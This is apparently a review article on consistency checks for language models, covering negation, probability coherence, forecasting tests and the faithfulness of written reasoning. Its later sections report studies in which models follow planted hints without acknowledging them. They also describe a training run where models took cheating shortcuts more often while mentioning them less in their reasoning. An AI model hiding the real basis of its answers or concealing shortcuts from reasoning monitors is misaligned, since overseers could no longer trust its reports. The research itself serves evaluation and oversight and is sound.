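Larger models passed less often. Gemma 3's pass rate fell from 79.7% with 270 million parameters to 45.2% with 12 billion. Between the smallest and largest versions tested, the pass rate fell from 68.7% to 50.0% for Llama 3 and from 82.8% to 64.1% for Qwen3. Pass rates for transitivity declined similarly.

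The formula helps explain how a model could give both true statements more support and still score lower. Suppose a small model has p = 0.3 and q = 0.3. It scores 1 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.79 and passes. A larger model with p = 0.9 and q = 0.6 scores 1 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.64 and fails. A model with p below 0.25 passes whatever the value of q.

The larger Gemma models favoured the more specific word. On average, the smallest model rated the broader statement 0.17 higher than the specific one, while the largest rated it 0.24 lower. Since "dog" and "mammal" are alternatives for the next word, this may partly reflect which is the more natural ending. Richardson and colleagues caution against concluding that larger models are worse reasoners.

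### Questions with "not"

Recent models still often ignore a "not" in a simple question. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any city other than Madrid would be a suitable answer to the negated question. When a model answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. The figure was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5.

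When the models did change their answer, they nearly always gave one of the right type, such as another city. They were more likely to repeat an answer if they had been confident in it. McCoy and colleagues found a similar bias towards probable answers in cipher and arithmetic tasks.

However, the questions are strange. Few people would ask what is not the capital of Spain, and a person might reasonably assume that the "not" was a mistake. The researchers used GPT-5.6 Luna to remove ungrammatical and ambiguous questions, but told it to accept unusual ones. Some repeated answers may therefore come from a model treating the "not" as a mistake and answering the question without it.

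A model can also register the word "not" without changing its answer. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026; a different team from LGMT's) tested six open-weight models on incomplete sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", comparing the probabilities of one right and one wrong ending. The models gave the right ending the higher probability for 92% to 97% of sentences without negation, but for only 45% to 58% of negated ones.

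Adding the negation shifted the odds in the right direction in 95% to 98% of cases, but often by too little to overcome the model's original preference. When the researchers disabled some of the later processing in Llama 3.1 8B, its accuracy on negated sentences rose from 50.5% to 67.8%. A test that checks only the final answer can't distinguish a model that responds too weakly to "not" from one that doesn't respond to it at all.

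### Misreading the question or reasoning badly

A model can fail a logical check because it misunderstands the question or because it makes a bad inference. To judge whether "It is not the case that it is not true that cats are mammals" is true, a model only has to know one familiar fact and keep track of two negations, so an error there is probably one of comprehension. Concluding that an animal must be a dog because it is a mammal is an error of inference, which can occur even when the question contains no negation.

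*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* words questions about the same inference in several ways. For example, a model might be told that Savir must be at a party and asked whether it follows that he will probably be there. Across 29 models, accuracy was 67.7% when the question began "Does it follow that" and 29.2% when it began "Does it not follow that". The researchers turned off written reasoning wherever they could, so the results mostly describe direct answers.

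An accuracy of 29.2% on yes-or-no questions is well below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that many models interpreted the question differently from the answer key. "Is it not correct that he will come?" can be a request for agreement, as in "He will come, won't he?" Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered yes to 23.5% of questions that used "incorrect" or "invalid", but to 84.5% of the matching questions that used "not correct" or "not valid", and its accuracy fell from 78.5% to 17.5%. Many English speakers would interpret the question as Claude apparently did, so the low accuracy is weak evidence of bad reasoning.

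Some models fail for the simpler reason that they favour one answer. Qwen3 0.6B, for example, answered yes to nearly every question. To expose such biases, the researchers calculated each model's accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer was yes and for those whose correct answer was no, then took the lower figure. Only nine of the 29 models scored above 50%. Only ten did when questions containing negation were excluded, so negation was not the main reason for the low scores.

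When a model scores low on a test that measures comprehension directly, the answer format may be the cause. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, showed Qwen3 4B ten worked examples and asked which words in a new sentence a "not" applied to. It got 76.0% right when it had to copy out the words, 32.6% when it had to give only the last one, and none when it had to label every word with a 0 or a 1.

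A better control is to ask about the same inference without negation. On plain questions, Gemma 4 31B accepted 97.7% of valid inferences and rejected 98.0% of invalid ones. On negated questions, its accuracy fell to 76.1% for valid inferences and 37.2% for invalid ones, so most of its errors on negated questions came from the wording. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 99.4% of valid inferences on plain questions but rejected only 64.8% of invalid ones. One type of invalid inference in the test goes from "Savir will probably come" and "Ashwin will probably come" to "Both will probably come". If each has a 60% chance of coming and their decisions are independent, the chance that both come is 36%.

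## Whether probability estimates fit together

Probability estimates are coherent when they jointly obey the rules of probability, which a tester can check years before the outcomes are known. Asking for probabilities gives the tester more to check than asking for yes-or-no answers. For example, whether Savir and Ashwin will probably both come depends on how likely each of them is to come, which a yes-or-no answer doesn't reveal. Probabilities also let the tester measure how far the estimates are from obeying a rule, while yes-or-no answers show only whether they contradict each other.

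### Four rules

Write P(A) for a model's estimate that A will happen, and P(B given A) for its estimate that B will happen if A does. Most checks use one of these rules:

| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Complement | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Conjunction bounds | max(P(A) + P(B) − 1, 0) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)) |
| Conditional probability | P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) |
| Total probability | P(A) = P(B) × P(A given B) + P(not B) × P(A given not B) |

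Suppose a model estimates a 60% chance that Savir comes and a 60% chance that Ashwin comes. The chance that both come must then be between 20% and 60%. If the model also estimates an 80% chance that Ashwin comes given that Savir does, the conditional rule puts the chance that both come at 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%. By the law of total probability, the chance that Ashwin comes if Savir doesn't must then be 30%, because 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6.

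### The Dutch book argument

The traditional argument for these rules is about betting. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) explains that someone whose degree of belief in an event is 0.6 should be willing to risk 6 euros to win 4. To that person, 60 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays €1 if the event happens.

If a forecaster gives each of the two main US parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, a bookmaker can sell it a ticket on each party for 60 cents, with each ticket paying €1 if that party wins. At most one party can win, so the bookmaker takes in €1.20, pays out at most €1 and keeps at least 20 cents. If a forecaster's estimates for an event and its complement add up to only 90%, the bookmaker can buy both tickets from it for 90 cents and collect €1. A set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens is called a Dutch book.

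In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) base a test on Bruno de Finetti's 1937 theorem that estimates for a finite set of events are coherent exactly when no Dutch book against them exists.

Coherent estimates can still be inaccurate. Andrews and Sarkar note that a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150% is coherent. The theorem's guaranteed loss is also hypothetical, since a model that answers questions isn't taking bets. Andrews and Sarkar use the profit from such bets only as a measure of incoherence, and they describe coherence as a property of a model's responses, which may not correspond to anything like beliefs.

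Incoherence does have a provable cost in accuracy, though. The usual measure of accuracy for forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the estimate and the outcome:

Brier score = average of (estimate − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 60% to both an event and its complement averages (0.4² + 0.6²) / 2 = 0.26 whichever happens. Changing both estimates to 50% would lower the average to 0.25, which is the score a 50% forecast always gets.

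*Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) cites a proof that for any incoherent set of estimates, some coherent set scores better whatever the outcome. But most coherent sets are not guaranteed to do so. Changing the same two estimates to 90% and 10% would give a score of 0.01 or 0.81, depending on the outcome.

### Measuring the size of a violation

The simplest measure for the complement rule is how far the sum of the two estimates is from 1. Estimates of 0.50 and 0.60 get the same score as 0.89 and 0.01, since both pairs miss by 0.10. But the disagreement is proportionally much larger in the second pair, because an estimate of 0.89 for A implies 0.11 for "not A", which is 11 times the stated 0.01.

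Log-odds are a scale that makes such differences visible:

log-odds(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has 2.2 and 99% has 4.6. Going from 1% to 2% is about as large a step on this scale as going from 33% to 50%.

Paleka and colleagues use a measure with the same sensitivity to extreme values. They treat a model's estimates as the opening prices in a market and calculate how much a trader could be sure of winning. A trader who moves the price of an event from a to b receives

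ln b − ln a if the event happens

ln(1 − b) − ln(1 − a) if it doesn't

Suppose the model's estimates are p for A and q for "not A". The trader moves the price of A to r and the price of "not A" to 1 − r, so that they add up to 1. The total winnings are then

2 ln r − ln[p(1 − q)] if A happens

2 ln(1 − r) − ln[(1 − p)q] if A doesn't happen

Raising r increases the winnings if A happens and reduces them if it doesn't. The guaranteed profit is therefore greatest where the two amounts are equal, at

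r = √(p(1 − q)) / (√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

Substituting this value gives

guaranteed profit = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

If the estimates are coherent, q = 1 − p, the expression in brackets equals 1 and the profit is zero. Three incoherent pairs give:

| P(A) | P(not A) | Total | Trader's price for A | Guaranteed profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.10 | 0.45 | 0.010 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.50 | 0.041 |
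| 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.057 |

Paleka and colleagues count a violation when the profit reaches 0.01, roughly the profit in the first row. This threshold allows for small variations between runs, since 0.50 and 0.51 give a profit of only 0.0001. But it allows much less variation near 0 and 1. A model that answers 0.96 and 0.01 fails, although the sum of its estimates is only 0.03 below 1.

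### The first tests on language models

Fluri and colleagues applied consistency checks to forecasts and legal decisions as well as chess. A sports record can only improve with time, but GPT-4's predictions of future records moved in both directions. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record.

Zhu and Griffiths took their checks from research on human judgement. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models about 24 pairs of events, such as whether a random day in England would be rainy and whether it would be cold. They then combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, such as

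P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

The sums deviated from zero in the same pattern as people's do. Sums with equal numbers of added and subtracted terms were near zero. Sums with one more added term than subtracted terms were above zero, and those with two more were further from zero.

A pull towards 50% would produce this pattern. Suppose a model outputs 0.8θ + 0.1 when its underlying estimate is θ. If the underlying estimates in the formula are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, it outputs 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50, and the sum is 0.10 instead of zero. Each extra added term contributes another 0.10. Zhu and Griffiths favour this type of explanation, in which the model combines evidence with a prior expectation, but they accept that random noise in the judgements could produce the same pattern.

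A model can satisfy the complement rule in every negation check even if all its estimates are too close to 50%. For example, if its underlying estimates for a statement and its negation are 0.3 and 0.7 but it states 0.34 and 0.66, the stated estimates still add up to 1.

### Ten checks on forecasts

Paleka and colleagues wanted to know whether coherence predicts accuracy. They collected 242 questions from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold and generated others from news articles, all about events that happened after the models' training data ended. GPT-4o combined the questions into related sets, and an automated check removed sets that didn't have the intended logical structure. Each forecaster was a language model with or without written reasoning, and most answered 5,000 sets.

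The table shows how often o1-mini, an early reasoning model, broke each rule. It also shows the correlation, across forecasters, between average violation size and Brier score. A positive correlation means that less coherent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

| Check | Rule | o1-mini violations, website questions | o1-mini violations, news questions | Correlation, website questions | Correlation, news questions |
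|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% | 52% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A reworded) | 56% | 53% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 27% | 18% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And–or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 65% | 57% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | Conjunction bounds | 24% | 23% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | max(P(A), P(B)) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, P(A) + P(B)) | 48% | 48% | 0.14 | −0.24 |
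| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 60% | 63% | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 66% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) | 30% | 54% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | Total probability | 47% | 45% | 0.20 | −0.11 |

o1-mini broke the paraphrase rule about as often as the negation rule. Paraphrasing involves no logic, so most of the negation violations may come from answers that vary with wording or between runs, and not from any difficulty with "not". The low rates for consequence and "and" aren't evidence of better reasoning either, because those rules are inequalities, which are easier to satisfy.

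The correlations are high for both conditional checks and erratic for negation, possibly because conditional checks are harder to pass with uninformative answers. A forecaster that always answers 50% satisfies the negation rule but breaks the conditional one, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. This forecaster would fail only three of the ten checks, "but" and the two conditional ones, and these have the three highest correlations on news questions. On website questions, however, the correlation for "but" is only 0.20.

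Paleka and colleagues used eight language models and warn that they tested few forecasters. With eight independent data points, about 95% of correlations between unrelated quantities would fall between −0.7 and 0.7. Both negation figures are within that range. The 0.92 for the conditional check is outside it, but it is the highest of 20 correlations, so it is probably partly due to luck.

Better models may also be better at both tasks. The forecasters' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38 on the two sets of questions. The ten checks combined correlated only slightly more strongly, at 0.62 and 0.49.

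The checks are most useful when no accuracy score is available. Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 of them for events due to be settled by 2028, and tried using the trader's prices to correct a forecaster's answers. Correcting answers this way raises the separate question of what happens when a model is made to pass the checks.

### Share prices and irrelevant remarks

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models, including several from 2026. They showed each model 60 days of a share's returns and asked about the next day's return, which could fall into any of four ranges. These ranges can be grouped into 14 events, excluding the impossible and certain ones. Each model estimated the probability of each event in a separate conversation.

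They measured incoherence as the largest profit a bookmaker could guarantee per dollar staked. In one case, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to a return falling in each of two neighbouring ranges, but 0.8167 to it falling in either. A bookmaker who stakes a third of a dollar on each of the three estimates makes (0.8167 − 0.4000 − 0.3833) / 3, or about 1.1 cents. The estimates can be made coherent if each may move by up to 0.011, which equals the bookmaker's profit per dollar, but not if the limit is any lower.

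The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, so Mistral's estimates would typically need corrections of up to 20 percentage points. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the models ranked in nearly the same order on both measures (a rank correlation of 0.91). This supports a link between coherence and accuracy across models more strongly than the earlier study did, though it covers only one type of question. Some models' training data may also have included the outcomes, which would improve their Brier scores.

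Randomness explains little of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence, since 95% of its answers were identical in all five runs. Adding the irrelevant remark "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" made its estimates significantly less coherent, and the worst such remark increased incoherence about tenfold. Asking for all 14 estimates in one request almost eliminated the incoherence, presumably because the model could then adjust them to fit each other.

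### Inferring a hidden fact

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tests whether seven current models obey the rule of total probability when the answer depends on a fact they have to infer. In one item, the model estimates how likely a textile plant is to close by the end of the year. Claims like this are true 30% of the time. One news source reports that the plant will close, and two, including the *Vigoum Gazette*, report that it won't. Careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%. The model has to infer which sources are careful from how many of each source's past reports proved correct.

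The correct probability that the *Gazette* is careful is 0.258. The plant has a 0.114 chance of closing if the *Gazette* is careful and a 0.374 chance if it is careless. The overall chance of closure must therefore be

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

These are the true values, not a model's answers. To test a model, Potash asks for all five probabilities in separate conversations and calculates

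residual = log-odds(direct answer) − log-odds(answer implied by the other four)

If a model got the other four right but put the chance of closure at 0.40, its residual would be −0.41 − (−0.81), or about 0.41.

A residual can come from unstable answers as well as from incoherent ones. To separate the two, Potash asked 60 of the items in three wordings. Residuals of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3 would point to real incoherence, while 0.3, 0 and −0.3 would point to noise. The calculation across all these items is

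noise² = average variance of an item's three residuals

persistent incoherence² = average of (an item's mean residual)² − noise² / 3

The subtraction is necessary because an average of three noisy residuals is rarely exactly zero, even if the model is coherent. The model answered each wording once, so the noise combines the effect of rewording with variation between runs.

| Model | Average size of residual | Persistent incoherence (95% interval) | Noise | Correlation between size of residual and error | Reasoning tokens per answer |
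|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) | 0.16 | 0.62 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) | 0.34 | 0.50 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) | 0.30 | 0.53 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) | 0.51 | 0.57 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) | 0.50 | 0.49 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) | 0.53 | 0.55 | 6,700 |
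| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) | 0.64 | 0.40 | 1,100 |

The two most coherent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, were off by less than two percentage points on average. Gemini and GLM had the same average residual, but apparently for different reasons. GLM's residuals mostly scattered around zero, so averaging several answers should help. Much of Gemini's incoherence persisted when the wording changed. DeepSeek was almost exact on most items and consistently wrong on a few. Its persistent figure is higher than its average because the persistent figure gives extra weight to large residuals.

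The persistent errors also varied in direction from item to item, so a fixed correction wouldn't remove them. But this part of the study had only 83 residuals per model, so the intervals are wide, and those for Gemini and GLM overlap.

The models had little trouble when an item supplied every number and involved a single calculation. The largest residuals, averaging 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku, came from claims made up of several linked parts, with reliability described only in words such as "almost always correct". Both models had residuals of 0.11 or less on verbal descriptions of machine faults, so vague wording alone wasn't the main cause.

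### What a residual reveals about accuracy

Every item has a true answer, so Potash could compare incoherence with error. Within each model, items with larger residuals had larger errors in the direct answer, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.62. Items with residuals above 0.5 had 2.2 to 4.8 times the average error of items with residuals of at most 0.1. A correlation within a model is more useful to someone relying on that model than a correlation across models, because it suggests which of the model's answers to distrust.

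Potash notes that part of the relationship is automatic. If the direct and implied answers differ by 0.5, they can't both be within 0.2 of the truth. But you can't tell from the residual which one is wrong. When the two answers differed by more than 0.5, the implied answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% of the time for Haiku.

A small residual is weaker evidence, because estimates can fit together and still be wrong. On items with residuals of at most 0.1, the models' average errors ranged from 0.21 to 0.41, which is 5 to 10 percentage points near 50%. Some of this error comes from how models translate words like "usually" into numbers, which may differ from the numbers the item is based on.

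Models that reasoned at greater length weren't more coherent. The two most coherent models wrote the least, and DeepSeek wrote about 40 times as much as GPT-6.1 Sol but came third. Those models differ in many other ways, so Potash also compared the three wordings of each item within a model. Reasoning length was almost unrelated to coherence there too, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.13. But these lengths varied naturally at a fixed setting, so the study didn't test whether increasing a model's reasoning effort helps, as increasing it did for most categories in CRTBench.

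The same method revealed that two models confused correlation with causation. A table showed how many batteries kept their capacity after slow or fast charging, and technicians had used slow charging more often on batteries from the better production line. DeepSeek was asked to estimate how many batteries would keep their capacity if all of them were charged slowly. It answered 0.6735, which is the success rate among the batteries that *were* charged slowly. Its own estimates for the two production lines implied the correct answer, 0.605. GLM made the same mistake about fast charging on the same item.

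### A model that outputs only probabilities

Some newer models return a probability instead of text. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested one such model, Jev, on 160 items that each had exactly one correct label out of three. For example, a statement could follow from a text, contradict it or do neither. Jev was asked separately whether each label was right, whether it was not right, and whether one of the other two was right.

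Jev's probabilities for a label and its negation should add up to 1, but their sum was off by 0.064 on average. Repeating the same questions suggested that noise alone would produce a gap of only 0.013. The error was larger for the three labels together, whose probabilities should also add up to 1. Their sum averaged 1.14 and was above 1 for 159 of the 160 items.

Both results at least partly fit the pull towards 50% described earlier. On average, Jev's probabilities were 0.047 too high for single labels and 0.043 too low for "one of the other two", so the errors nearly cancel when the two are added. When the probabilities of three single labels are added, the errors add up instead. The questions with "not" don't fit this pattern, because their average probability was almost exactly right.

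For comparison, Li and colleagues gave the questions to Qwen3.8-27B and obtained its probabilities in two ways. When they used the probability that its first word was "yes" or "no", the sum of the probabilities for a statement and its negation differed from 1 by 0.293 on average, and the model rejected both in 196 of 480 pairs. When they asked it to write down a probability, the average difference fell to 0.122, and the model accepted both more often than it rejected both. Measured coherence therefore depends on both the model and how the tester obtains its probabilities.

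The comparison also depends on how the tester summarises the violations. Qwen's written probabilities broke the rule by more than 0.1 in 11.9% of pairs, compared with 19.0% for Jev, but Qwen's violations above that threshold were far larger.

Researchers can also estimate probabilities from a model's internal activity, though this is not a black-box check. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, did this for 12 models using classifiers trained on labelled statements. They found the estimates approximately coherent, but some of the coherence may come from the classifiers.

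### Passing the famous test and failing an obscure one

The best-known way people violate the rules of probability is the conjunction fallacy, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1983. After reading about a politically active woman called Linda, most people judged her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. The first cannot be more likely than the second, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

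Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, found that current models rarely make this mistake. They also tested monotonicity, the rule that an estimate should keep moving in the same direction as evidence accumulates. A student's chance of passing an exam, for instance, shouldn't fall as they complete more practice papers. The models broke this rule in about 30% of pairs:

| Model | Conjunction violations | Monotonicity violations |
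|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 29.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 33.3% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5% | 29.3% |
| Mistral Large | 10% | 27.8% |

The gap is too large to be due to chance, even though the monotonicity test has only 72 pairs and the conjunction test has fewer items. It also appeared in all ten languages in which Cho and Koshiyama tested three of the models.

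Familiarity might explain it, since textbooks and websites often discuss the Linda problem, and models do better on tasks that are common in their training data, as McCoy and colleagues showed with ciphers and arithmetic. A model could also pass by lowering its estimate whenever a question contains two conditions, without working out how likely they are together. The test checks only that P(A and B) doesn't exceed P(A), so a model that gave two events 90% each and their conjunction 30% would pass, although the conjunction must be at least 80% likely.

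Results from less familiar questions are mixed. o1-mini broke the conjunction bounds on about a quarter of forecasting questions, but it is an older model, and that test also checked the lower bound. In Potash's study, Haiku's direct estimates for claims with several parts tended to be higher than its other answers implied, as in the conjunction fallacy, while Gemini's tended to be lower.

Cho and Koshiyama instead suggest that post-training corrects one-step errors more easily than multi-step ones. A conjunction check takes a single comparison, while their monotonicity test requires consistent changes over four steps of evidence. They didn't test this explanation against familiarity.

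The monotonicity test may also be harder because the correct answers are closer together. Suppose each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of five points. If adding a second condition should lower the probability by 20 points, the model will get the order wrong less than 1% of the time. If one more piece of evidence should raise it by four points, the model will get the order wrong about 29% of the time, even if it understands both rules equally well.

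The benchmark's main result needs similar care. Cho and Koshiyama asked 16 models for the chance that something would succeed and, separately, the chance that it would fail. They classified 14 of the models as optimistic because of a positive score on

skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

The skew score equals P(success) + P(failure) − 100, so overestimating failure raises it just as much as overestimating success, and a positive score doesn't identify which estimate is too high. In a breakdown of six models, Haiku's estimates averaged 49.8% for success and 56.4% for failure, yet its skew of about +6 counts as optimism.

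A tester could check whether familiarity matters by disguising the conjunction questions so they no longer resemble the Linda problem, and by choosing monotonicity questions whose correct answers are equally far apart. If the models then failed both tests equally often, their near-perfect scores on the original conjunction questions would be weak evidence of how well they handle probability elsewhere.

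## Using paired questions to test written reasoning

The checks described so far compare final answers, so they don't test whether the steps a model writes out are sound. In one competition problem, the task is to find every positive whole number n for which the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly answered that only n = 1 works. But for n = 2 it tried only one set of values, which failed. It then ruled out every larger n "after careful examination of the constraints", though it never carried out that examination. If a tester renamed the variables, the model would probably give the same correct answer and pass.

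Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, collected such shortcuts from six models. When they showed Claude its own step in a new conversation, it labeled the step obviously invalid. The shortcuts also tended to recur, appearing in 65% of new attempts at problems that had already produced one, compared with a base rate of 18.8%.

The model may also not have used the written steps to reach its answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls this post-hoc reasoning when the model's answer is fixed before it writes the first step. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Faithfulness does not depend on whether the reasoning is correct.

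A model can also give a wrong answer after correct written reasoning. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) pressured Qwen3-32B to change its answers. When an answer first changed from right to wrong, the written reasoning was still right about half the time.

### Does the reasoning mention what changed the answer?

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues tested the faithfulness of written reasoning by changing prompts in ways that shouldn't affect the answer. They put worked examples before multiple-choice questions, and in one version they reordered the options so that the right answer in every example was (A). In another, they added a suggested answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and that the models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

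This design needs no answer key. The tester compares the model's answers with and without the added feature. If they differ, the reasoning should mention the feature, and an explanation that leaves it out is incomplete even if it looks convincing.

Chen, Benton and colleagues applied the idea to reasoning models in 2025, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer, and Young counted the cases in which a model switched to that answer. Two automatic methods then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint:

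| Hint | Switched answers | Acknowledged, judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, judged by keywords and three other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A tag labelled as the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
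| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods disagree most about the professor because the keyword rules accept any mention of the professor's opinion, while Claude had to decide whether the argument depended on that opinion. A model that writes "The professor prefers B, but I'll work it out myself" and then chooses B would satisfy the keyword rules without admitting that the opinion influenced its answer.

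By Claude's count, the models' overall rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly double its score in the 2025 study. Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints, so these percentages depend on the hints used as well as the model.

Some of the switches may have had nothing to do with the hint. Young ran each question only once without a hint and once with each hint, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against treating single runs as definitive evidence. A sixth type of hint, which moved the target answer to position (A), gives a rough idea of how many switches happen by chance. It produced only 186 switches in 5,976 runs, and some of those were probably chance. If 186 of the 650 switches in the table's first row were chance, and none of those mentioned the hint, the models acknowledged the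 hint in about 50% of the cases where it caused the switch, instead of 35.5%. The same correction would barely change the last row.

The measured rate of acknowledgement also depends on where the tester looks. In a cruder keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning traces but only 28.6% of their final responses. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its traces and none of its responses, so a user who saw only the responses would never learn about the hint.

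A model can also learn to stop mentioning something it still does. Google's October 2026 safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that applied training pressure directly to the written reasoning. Terms related to cheating shortcuts fell by 61%, but signs of such shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts taken without being mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

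### Reversing a comparison

Arcuschin and colleagues tested whether unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. They asked models questions such as "Is X larger than Y?" and, in a separate conversation, "Is Y larger than X?", a form of the reversal relation. The 4,834 pairs covered 29 properties, including the lengths of books, the release dates of films and the locations of lakes. The researchers chose fairly obscure subjects to make the questions harder, and left a gap between the two values so that a tie couldn't justify answering no to both questions.

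Each model wrote out its reasoning and answered each question ten times. A pair counted as unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points. The model also had to favour yes or no by at least five points across all questions of that type, and favour the same answer on that pair.

The researchers had an answer key, but the criteria don't require one. Let y₁ and y₂ be the shares of yes answers to the two questions. The correct answer is yes to one and no to the other, so if every response is a yes or a no,

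accuracy gap = |y₁ + y₂ − 1|

For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered yes 1% of the time when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and 37% of the time when asked the reverse. The gap is |0.01 + 0.37 − 1|, or 62 percentage points.

A consistent error has a gap of zero, so the test rightly doesn't count it as unfaithful. If a model has wrongly learned that the shorter of two books is longer, its explanation may accurately reflect that error.

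The table shows the percentage of unfaithful pairs for each model and the results of two control experiments that the researchers ran on some of the models. In one, models could answer "N/A". The other used 2,650 new pairs of places that differed in latitude but had nearly the same longitude, or vice versa.

| Model | Main test | "N/A" allowed | Matched places |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49 | 12.81 | 9.06 |
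| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42 | 4.76 | 4.72 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54 | – | 1.02 |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50 | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 70B (pretrained only) | 3.25 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17 | 1.03 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09 | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84 | 2.01 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23 | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.49 | 0.06 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45 | – | – |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37 | – | – |
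| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37 | – | 0.00 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 64,000 reasoning tokens | 0.25 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14 | – | 0.00 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 reasoning tokens | 0.04 | – | – |

All of these models date from 2024 or 2025. The reasoning models did well, but that may be partly because they sometimes declined to answer. Claude gave at least one unclear answer or refusal on 27.1% of the questions with the smaller reasoning budget, compared with 6.5% with the larger one.

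The results weren't due to chance in sampling. When the researchers collected 100 responses per question for the eight models with the lowest rates, an average of 76% of the unfaithful pairs still met the criteria. GPT-4o-mini's rate stayed between 12.7% and 13.7% at three temperatures.

### Bias, ignorance or an ambiguous question

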